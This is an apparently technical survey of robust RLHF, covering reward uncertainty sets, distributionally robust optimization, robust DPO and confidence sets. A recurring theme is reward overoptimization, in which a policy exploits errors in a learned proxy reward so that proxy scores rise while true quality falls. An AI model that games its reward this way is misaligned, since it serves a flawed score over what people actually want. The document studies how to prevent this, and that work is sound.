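# Minimax optimization over reward uncertainty sets and distributionally robust RLHF

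## The policy, the learned reward and the worst plausible reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model that continues text to answer as people would like. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and score new answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model until it produces high-scoring answers. The score is only an estimate, and it tends to be least reliable for kinds of answers that nobody compared. To account for this, minimax optimization over a reward uncertainty set replaces the single score with a set of scoring functions, all plausible given the evidence, and trains the language model to maximize its lowest score across the set. In distributionally robust RLHF, the set contains probability distributions over rewards, preference data or prompts instead of scoring functions.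 How cautious the trained model becomes, and about what, depends on the shape and size of the set.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. In RLHF, the policy is the language model. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a pretrained model that engineers have fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The next stage therefore collects comparisons, in which a labeller sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one.

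Getting from these marks to a score takes some assumption about how labellers choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden true reward $r^*$, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

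The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training finds the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The trained model $\hat r$ is the proxy reward.

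Suppose a reward model scores three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. If those were the true rewards, labellers would prefer A to B about 55% of the time and A to C about 69% of the time. Scores of 11.0, 10.8 and 10.2 would give the same percentages, because the percentages depend only on the differences between scores. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the policy that the next stage produces.

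That next stage maximizes the proxy reward while charging the policy for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. The exact solution is

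$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Nobody can compute this distribution directly for a real language model, since normalizing it would require summing over every possible response. Engineers approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. Direct preference optimization instead fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

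The solution is exponential in the reward, so an error in a response's score multiplies that response's weight. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy gives them about 72%, 27% and 1%. If A's score is too high by 0.4, that error alone has multiplied A's weight by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same error multiplies it by about 55.

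### Overoptimization

The harm from such errors is hard to measure with human labellers because the measurement needs an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

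As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. With distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-n and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose that form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the test included points they had not used to choose it. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

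When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy did not measurably improve, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. A more basic limit is that the gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers mark and what they want.

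The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, with win rates judged by GPT-4 used in place of the gold score.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, where true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once $K$ passes the order of $\log M$, further drift risks optimizing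 the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, $M$ ran from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak gold score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.571 for linear growth in $M$. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990), so the exact curve for that proxy is uncertain, but growth is slow either way. Five hundred times the data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from about 2.5 to 3.6. These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

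### Why the maximum lands on an overestimate

Suppose three responses all have a true reward of zero, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three, which optimization picks, averages about 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it maximization bias and writes it as $\mathbb{E}[\max_a X_a] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$.

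Selection can even make a harmful option look good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change whose true effect is $-e$, which is accepted only if an unbiased measurement with standard deviation $e$ comes out positive. Every accepted change is harmful but looks like an improvement, and the measurement overshoots its true effect by about $1.53e$ on average.

Simple noise of this kind explains why a policy falls short of its proxy score, but not why the gold score goes down. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the true reward's share of the total variance, so the true reward keeps rising. If reward and noise have equal variance, half of every apparent gain is real. For the true reward to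 decline, the errors must grow as the policy moves toward outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, and Gao and colleagues think this is mainly what happened. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Errors in the learned reward are large where comparisons are scarce, and optimization pushes the policy toward those regions. To be useful, a cautious method has to take into account where the errors could be.

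### The max-min objective

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the reward uncertainty set, the collection of reward functions that someone is prepared to treat as plausible. The central objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The minimax problem can be read as a game between two players. The first chooses a policy, and the second, the adversary, then chooses the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ under which that policy has the lowest expected reward. The adversary is just a name for the inner minimization. This lowest expected reward is the policy's worst-case value. If the true reward $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, the worst-case value cannot exceed the policy's true value, its expected reward under $r^*$, because $r^*$ is one of the rewards in the minimization. Maximizing the worst-case value therefore raises a lower bound on the true value.

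In the example with three responses, suppose labellers compared many responses like B and C but hardly any like A, so that A's score could be wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction, and B's and C's by up to 0.1 each.

| Response | Proxy score | Largest plausible error | Worst plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A policy that maximizes the proxy answers with A. The max-min policy answers with B, whose worst plausible reward is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A. If we keep the KL term, with the same uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.2$ as before, switching from the proxy to the max-min objective changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 72%, 27% and 1% to about 37%, 60% and 3%. Raising $\beta$ while still maximizing the proxy would flatten the distribution, but with a uniform reference policy A would stay more likely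 than B at every value of $\beta$. If the proxy scores were right, answering with B would earn 0.2 less reward than answering with A.

Couldn't one just subtract something from uncertain responses? Many methods do. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) replaces the proxy score with $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda u(x,y)$, where $u$ is an estimate of uncertainty and $\lambda$ a weight that the designer sets. The max-min objective can take a similar form, since the worst-case value equals the proxy value minus

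$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)\big].$$

Unlike a free-standing penalty, the deduction here follows from a claim about which rewards are plausible, and that claim can be checked against the preference data. The deduction also applies to the policy as a whole, and for some sets it can't be split into a separate deduction for each response. In a free-standing penalty, $\lambda$ and $u$ also imply a set of rewards, but perhaps one that nobody would defend. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten reward models score a suspicious response. Eight rate it highly and two flag it. A common rule takes the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance. With a large enough multiple, the result is lower than all ten scores, and no weighting of the ten models could justify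 it.

The adversary must be constrained, and the preference data are the obvious constraint. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a reward model to give the current policy a low score but add its prediction error on the recorded comparisons to the loss, which penalizes rewards that contradict the labellers. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains against the worst of a finite list of reward models. Both measure the policy's reward relative to that of the reference policy, because comparisons fix only differences between rewards. An adversary constrained only by the comparisons could lower every reward by a million without contradicting a single label. Either the uncertainty set must fix the overall level, or the objective must subtract the reward of some baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ so that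 the level cancels.

### Where the idea comes from

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which dates from the start of modern decision theory around the 1950s, ranks decisions by their worst outcomes and needs no probabilities for them. Robust optimization became a separate discipline in the 1970s by applying the rule to mathematical programs whose coefficients are known only to lie in some set. Robust control of Markov decision processes then extended the rule to problems in which each action affects the next state. In these problems, an adversary usually picks the transition probabilities, and sometimes the rewards. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, adopted pessimism because its value estimates, like a proxy reward, are too high for actions that the record hardly covers. Hahami and colleagues connect that work to RLHF and note that the uncertainty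 there is in the reward, because the transitions are deterministic when a language model writes text. The next state is just the text so far plus one more token. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's 2023 analysis supplied early theory for RLHF. Its main finding, as Aouad and colleagues summarize it, is that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data have adequate coverage.

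### Shape, size and criterion

Three choices determine how the max-min objective behaves: the shape of the uncertainty set, its size, and the criterion the adversary uses to choose the worst reward. The small example shows the effect of each.

The robust policy's preference for B depends on the size of the uncertainty set. If all three errors in the table shrink by the same factor, the preference lasts only until they reach two thirds of their original values. Below that, A has the better worst case and the robust policy agrees with the ordinary one. The shape of the set also matters, even at a fixed size. If every response could be wrong by 0.4, the worst rewards would be 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, and A would win. A set that allows every response the same error, independently of the others, never changes the ranking, however large the error is. If the errors share a single budget instead, the best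 policy may be a mixture of A and B.

The least obvious of the three choices is the criterion, which is what the adversary optimizes. The adversary can minimize the policy's reward or its improvement over a baseline, or it can maximize regret, the shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the same reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes all three choices explicit. Its uncertainty set contains every reward vector within a distance $\delta$ of the proxy, the norm used to measure that distance determines the set's shape, and the paper compares worst-case value with worst-case regret as criteria. In its experiments, optimizing worst-case value reached a lower peak gold reward than ordinary, non-robust PPO.

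## Choosing what the adversary may change: rewards, preference data or prompts

Before choosing the shape or size of an uncertainty set, a designer has to decide what is uncertain. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant on comparisons from university students who ask about Python. After release, the reward model may overrate certain answers, even for the same students and questions. Professional programmers may start using the assistant and prefer shorter answers than students do. Or the students may start asking about Rust. Researchers call protection against any of these changes "distributionally robust RLHF", but protection against one may not protect against the others.

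With $s$ for the labeller's choice, Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the probability of a comparison within a group of users as a product:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, s) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

The move to Rust changes $P(x)$, and the arrival of professionals who like short answers changes the last factor. An overrated answer is an error in the fitted reward function. It changes none of the three factors and would remain even if deployment matched the data exactly.

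The name "distributionally robust RLHF" also covers the method in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026), which places an ambiguity set over the training losses of segments within a response and so puts more weight on the difficult segments. The method is meant to address the large failures that small changes in a prompt's wording or format can cause. The paper reports a gain of 4.4 percentage points over the non-robust version of the method on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark.

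### Ambiguity sets and distances

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss under one distribution, usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of $n$ recorded examples a weight of $1/n$. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \,:\, D(P, \hat P) \le \alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

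Here $\hat P$ is the nominal distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set, $D$ measures distance from it, and $\alpha$ is the radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with the given moments, including many implausible ones, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. A set centred on a nominal distribution has an adjustable radius, so a designer can shrink it as data accumulate. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the use of such sets in RLHF to robust control, where the transition probabilities shift instead of the preference data.

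Unlike the Wasserstein distance, three of the usual distances are f-divergences, which average a function $f$ of the ratio $w(z) = P(z)/\hat P(z)$ over the nominal distribution.

| Distance | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[w \log w]$ | The average of $\log(P/\hat P)$ over examples from $P$ |
| Chi-squared | $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[(w-1)^2]$ | The average squared change in relative weight, which makes large increases expensive |
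| Total variation | $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\lvert w-1\rvert]$ | The share of probability that has to move to turn $\hat P$ into $P$ |
| Wasserstein, order $p$ | $\big(\min \mathbb{E}[d(z,z')^p]\big)^{1/p}$ | The least average cost of moving probability from $\hat P$ to $P$, where longer moves cost more |

The choice of distance determines whether the adversary can introduce examples that aren't in the dataset. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, some f-divergences, including KL, become infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an example that has none under $\hat P$. A KL adversary therefore can't add a question about Rust to a dataset that has none, but a Wasserstein adversary can, by moving a Python question to a new point nearby. This requires a definition of "nearby" for text, usually based on the distance between embeddings,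 the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text.

With KL, the inner maximization has a simple solution. Let example $i$ have loss $\ell_i$ and weight $q_i$. The adversary maximizes $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ subject to $\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \alpha$ and $\sum_i q_i = 1$. With multipliers $\tau$ and $\mu$ for the two constraints, setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i - \tau(\log(n q_i) + 1) - \mu = 0$, and therefore

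$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

A smaller radius means a larger $\tau$ and more equal weights. Suppose a reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 82% in three comparisons and only 30% in a fourth. The losses are about 0.2 for each of the first three and 1.2 for the fourth. At $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.12, the fourth comparison's weight rises from 25% to 48%. At $\tau = 0.5$, a radius of about 0.47, it rises to 71%.

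That fourth comparison may come from a kind of user whom the dataset underrepresents or from a labeller who clicked the wrong button, and it gets the same weight either way. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimizing for the *best* distribution in the set instead reproduces many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers. So protecting against a shift in the data can raise the weight of the same comparisons that protecting against bad labels would lower.

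### Reweighting for unfamiliar prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a model to keep its performance when prompts at deployment differ from those in training. They make both stages of RLHF robust. The reward model minimizes its worst-case loss over distributions $\mathcal{D}$ near the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}$:

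$$\min_r\; \max_{\mathcal{D}\,:\,d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}})\le\alpha}\; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy step takes the resulting proxy reward $\hat r$ as given:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\mathcal{D}\,:\,d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}})\le\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

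The adversary controls only the prompts in the policy step, but in the reward step it reweights whole comparisons, so it can also shift the preferences by emphasizing labels that the reward model predicts badly.

Both algorithms work on minibatches, small random samples of the data. Each reward model update draws $n$ comparisons, computes their losses, and finds the weights that maximize the weighted loss while staying within total variation distance $\alpha$ of equal weighting. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce that weighted loss. In each policy update, the policy first generates a response to each prompt, and the weights then favour the prompts where the KL-penalized reward is lowest.

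With total variation, the worst-case weights move a share $\alpha$ of the total probability from the lowest-loss examples to the highest-loss one. In the example with four comparisons, $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the weight of the badly fitted one from 25% to 45%. At $\alpha = 1$, each update uses only the worst example in its batch. The worst case within a minibatch of size $n$ is a biased estimate of the worst case over the whole distribution. Mandal and colleagues bound this bias by a term of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so the method needs large batches. For rewards linear in known features, they guarantee an error of order $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, each using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

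The reward models in the experiments were based on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, and trained on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, with standard errors from five runs. Accuracy is the percentage of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher.

| Radius $\alpha$ | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
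|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

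The best average is 0.6 points above standard training, about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points and Chat-Hard fell by 2.5. Accuracy collapsed at radii above 0.2, which is unsurprising when a single comparison dominates each update. Training also became erratic. Mandal and colleagues separately report one run at $\alpha = 0.4$ that scored 71.1% on one reasoning subset and at least 79.9% on the other six. The five-run average for reasoning was 52.1%, so some of the other runs must have scored far lower.

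They then trained policies on 5,000 items with a version of PPO that scales the rewards by the adversary's weights. At a radius of $\alpha = 0.1$, the score on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rose from 66.9 to 68.1, and the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, rose from 59.9 to 61.6. Other radii changed either score by at most one point. In a single run at $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks rose much more, from 45.9% to 55.9%. But a policy is correct on these tasks when it gives the better of two supplied responses the higher probability, so the result doesn't measure the quality of what the policy writes. The whole gain came from one subset, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy on the other six fell.

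The robust version of DPO produced steadier gains. The MT-Bench score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at $\alpha = 0.4$, and the HHH Alignment score from 69.2 to 70.6 at $\alpha = 0.8$. The largest improvement, from 60.9 to 64.5, was on held-out data from Unified-Feedback itself. Robust training should normally reduce performance when the distribution has not shifted, so the emphasis on hard examples probably helped for some other reason as well. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should improve reasoning.

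### Robust DPO and shifted preferences

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put the ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Their KL version, KLDPO, applies the exponential weights derived above to the DPO loss of each comparison, with $\tau$ as a setting that the engineer chooses. Their Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

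$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z;\theta)\|_2^2}.$$

The gradient here is with respect to the example $z$, not the parameters $\theta$. It is large for examples where a small change would change the loss a lot, and a Wasserstein adversary gains most by moving those examples. The penalty approximates the true worst case when the radius is small and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

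In their clearest test, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues shifted the preferences between training and evaluation. They used a GPT-2 model to score text for five emotions and generated preference labels from a mixture of the fear and anger scores, mostly fear. They evaluated the trained policies on mixtures with increasing weight on anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger increased, while both robust versions stayed stable. A second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 separate qualities. The researchers trained policies on equally weighted pairs of qualities and evaluated them on five qualities, three of which were absent from training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

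They also trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a collection of benchmark tasks with no controlled shift in preferences. With the 8-billion-parameter model and $\tau = 0.01$, KLDPO raised instruction following from 62% to 75% and mathematics from 3% to 22%, but lowered multistep reasoning from 44% to 36%. The DPO baseline may have been weak. Jian and Yang trained the same model with plain DPO, also on ArmoRM's labels but with a different pipeline, and it scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on mathematics, close to KLDPO's results. Jian and Yang also tested WDPO under shifted preferences on their own emotion benchmark, where it scored higher than DPO with a small Qwen model (84.0% against 82.9%) but lower with a small Llama model (85.3% against 86.9%).

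Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved that the parameter error of both robust versions of DPO shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. This left open whether robust DPO needs much more data. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, later improved the analysis and obtained a squared error of order $d/n$ for both, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This restores the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, so the slower rate was a weakness of the first proof. Both results assume a log-linear policy and adequate coverage.

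Should the adversary be able to change the entire comparison? *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that it should change only the label. More data will reduce the uncertainty about prompts and responses, but human preferences are noisy however much data anyone collects. Jian and Yang work out what a label adversary does. Let it flip the label of each comparison with probability up to $\alpha$, and let $M$ be the DPO margin, $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The worst-case loss is

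$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \alpha \max(M, 0),$$

which for $0 < \alpha < \tfrac12$ is smallest at $M = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as $M$ grows. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the best margin is about 2.9. A label adversary therefore makes the policy less confident about every comparison, while a KL adversary over whole comparisons makes it concentrate on those it fits worst.

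Jian and Yang's full method gives the adversary separate radii for user-group proportions, prompts and labels. They also trained versions with only one kind of perturbation and tested each under several shifts. With the Qwen model and shifted preferences, perturbing only the prompts gave 85.0% accuracy and perturbing only the labels gave 83.3%, so matching the adversary to the expected shift was not the best choice in that test. Perturbing prompt embeddings may be a good general regularizer that helps for reasons largely unrelated to prompt shift.

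### When a distribution over rewards reduces to its mean

People disagree about what makes a good response, so it seems natural to let the adversary choose a distribution $P$ over reward functions, with different functions for different users. Wang and colleagues show that for expected reward this adds nothing to a plain set of reward functions. A policy's value under $P$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r_P(x,y)\big], \qquad \bar r_P(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

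The order of the two averages doesn't matter because the value is linear in the reward and every user gets the same policy. A response that half the users score 1.8 and half score 0.2 counts the same as one that everyone scores 1.0.

Now let the nominal distribution put all its probability on the proxy $\hat r$, and let the ambiguity set be a Wasserstein ball of radius $\alpha$, with the cost of a move given by the $\ell_p$ distance between the vectors of rewards for one prompt's responses. The possible mean rewards for that prompt are exactly

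$$\{\, s : \|s - \hat r\|_p \le \alpha \,\}.$$

The adversary can make the mean any point $s$ in this ball by putting all its probability on $s$. It cannot move the mean outside the ball, because the distance between two means is at most the average distance moved. The distributional problem therefore reduces to the max-min problem over an ordinary reward uncertainty set, and the same reduction holds for the regret criterion that Wang and colleagues prefer.

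The reduction works only when the objective is linear in the reward. It fails if the designer cares about the worst-served group of users, because averaging hides that group. It also fails for the reward model's training loss, because $\log\sigma$ is not linear. A KL ball around a point mass at $\hat r$ contains only that point mass, so KL ambiguity over rewards needs a spread-out nominal distribution, such as the scores that several reward models give to one response.

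### What prompt robustness leaves unprotected

Suppose the reward model overrates response A from the earlier example by 0.4 on every prompt. Any reweighting of the prompts leaves the average error in A's reward at 0.4. The policy step of Mandal and colleagues' method keeps $\hat r$ fixed, so the adversary can't correct this error.

The prompt adversary has no effect on the policy in the idealized case where the policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently. The ordinary RLHF solution then already maximizes the KL-penalized proxy reward on every prompt, so it also maximizes every weighted average over prompts, including the worst one. In the earlier example, the robust policy would still answer with A 72% of the time. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving on some can mean getting worse on others. Reweighting shifts this trade-off in favor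 of prompts on which the policy earns little proxy reward, whether or not the proxy is right.

Robust reward fitting can do somewhat more, because it may correct $\hat r$ on comparisons that ordinary training fits badly, but it can only reweight comparisons that someone made. Sahu and Wells treat distribution shift and overoptimization as the same problem, yet overoptimization can occur even when the prompts and users stay the same, because the policy's responses change. This shifts $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$, which Jian and Yang keep fixed because the dataset fixes the response pairs. Guarding against a reward model that overrates answers like A everywhere requires an adversary that can lower A's reward.

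## Building a confidence set of rewards from human comparisons

A confidence set is a set of rewards, computed from the labellers' comparisons, that contains the true reward $r^*$ with a stated probability such as 95%. It limits how far the adversary may lower a reward. The two standard constructions both date from 2023. One includes every reward that fits the labels almost as well as the best-fitting reward. The other is an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters of a linear reward.

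### The likelihood set

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate rewards, for example every reward that a certain neural network can represent. The log-likelihood of a candidate adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the labellers' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

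The proxy reward $\hat r$ is the candidate with the highest log-likelihood. The set contains every candidate that comes within a slack $\zeta$ of it:

$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r \in \mathcal{G} \;:\; \mathcal{L}(r) \ge \mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \zeta \,\big\}.$$

How much slack does it take to keep the true reward in? Suppose first that $\mathcal{G}$ is a finite list of $M$ rewards, and pick any one of them. Divide the probability it gives to all the labels by the probability that $r^*$ gives to them. If the labels really come from $r^*$, this ratio averages exactly 1, because for each comparison

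$$\sum_{o} P_{r^*}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^*}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1,$$

where $o$ runs over the two possible choices. A non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. Adding up these probabilities over the list, the chance that any candidate beats $r^*$ by more than $\log(M/\delta)$ in log-likelihood is at most $\delta$. A slack of $\zeta = \log(M/\delta)$ therefore keeps $r^*$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that is a slack of 16.8.

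For an infinite class, Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with the number of small brackets needed to cover all the preference probabilities the class can produce. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

The slack hardly depends on the number of comparisons, $n$. If a candidate predicts the wrong preferences on the kinds of pairs that labellers see, its log-likelihood falls below the maximum by an amount proportional to $n$, which eventually exceeds the slack and removes the candidate from the set. A candidate that matches $r^*$ on those pairs stays in the set however wrong it is elsewhere, so the set shrinks only in the directions that the comparisons test.

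### The ellipsoid for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and response. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the survey by Liu and colleagues gives $d = 4{,}096$. Fitting $\theta$ is then a logistic regression on the feature differences $z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^1) - \phi(x_i, y_i^0)$, and the shape of the confidence set comes from their covariance:

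$$\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \Theta = \Big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f \Big\}, \qquad \|u\|_A = \sqrt{u^\top A\, u}.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed often and by a lot, and long where they hardly differed. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps it finite in directions that no comparison touches. The radius is

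$$f = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the length of $\theta$ and $c$ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope the function $\sigma$ can have. If no two responses differ in reward by more than $\Delta$, then $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta})$. (The lemma as printed has half this exponent, but its proof uses the full range.)

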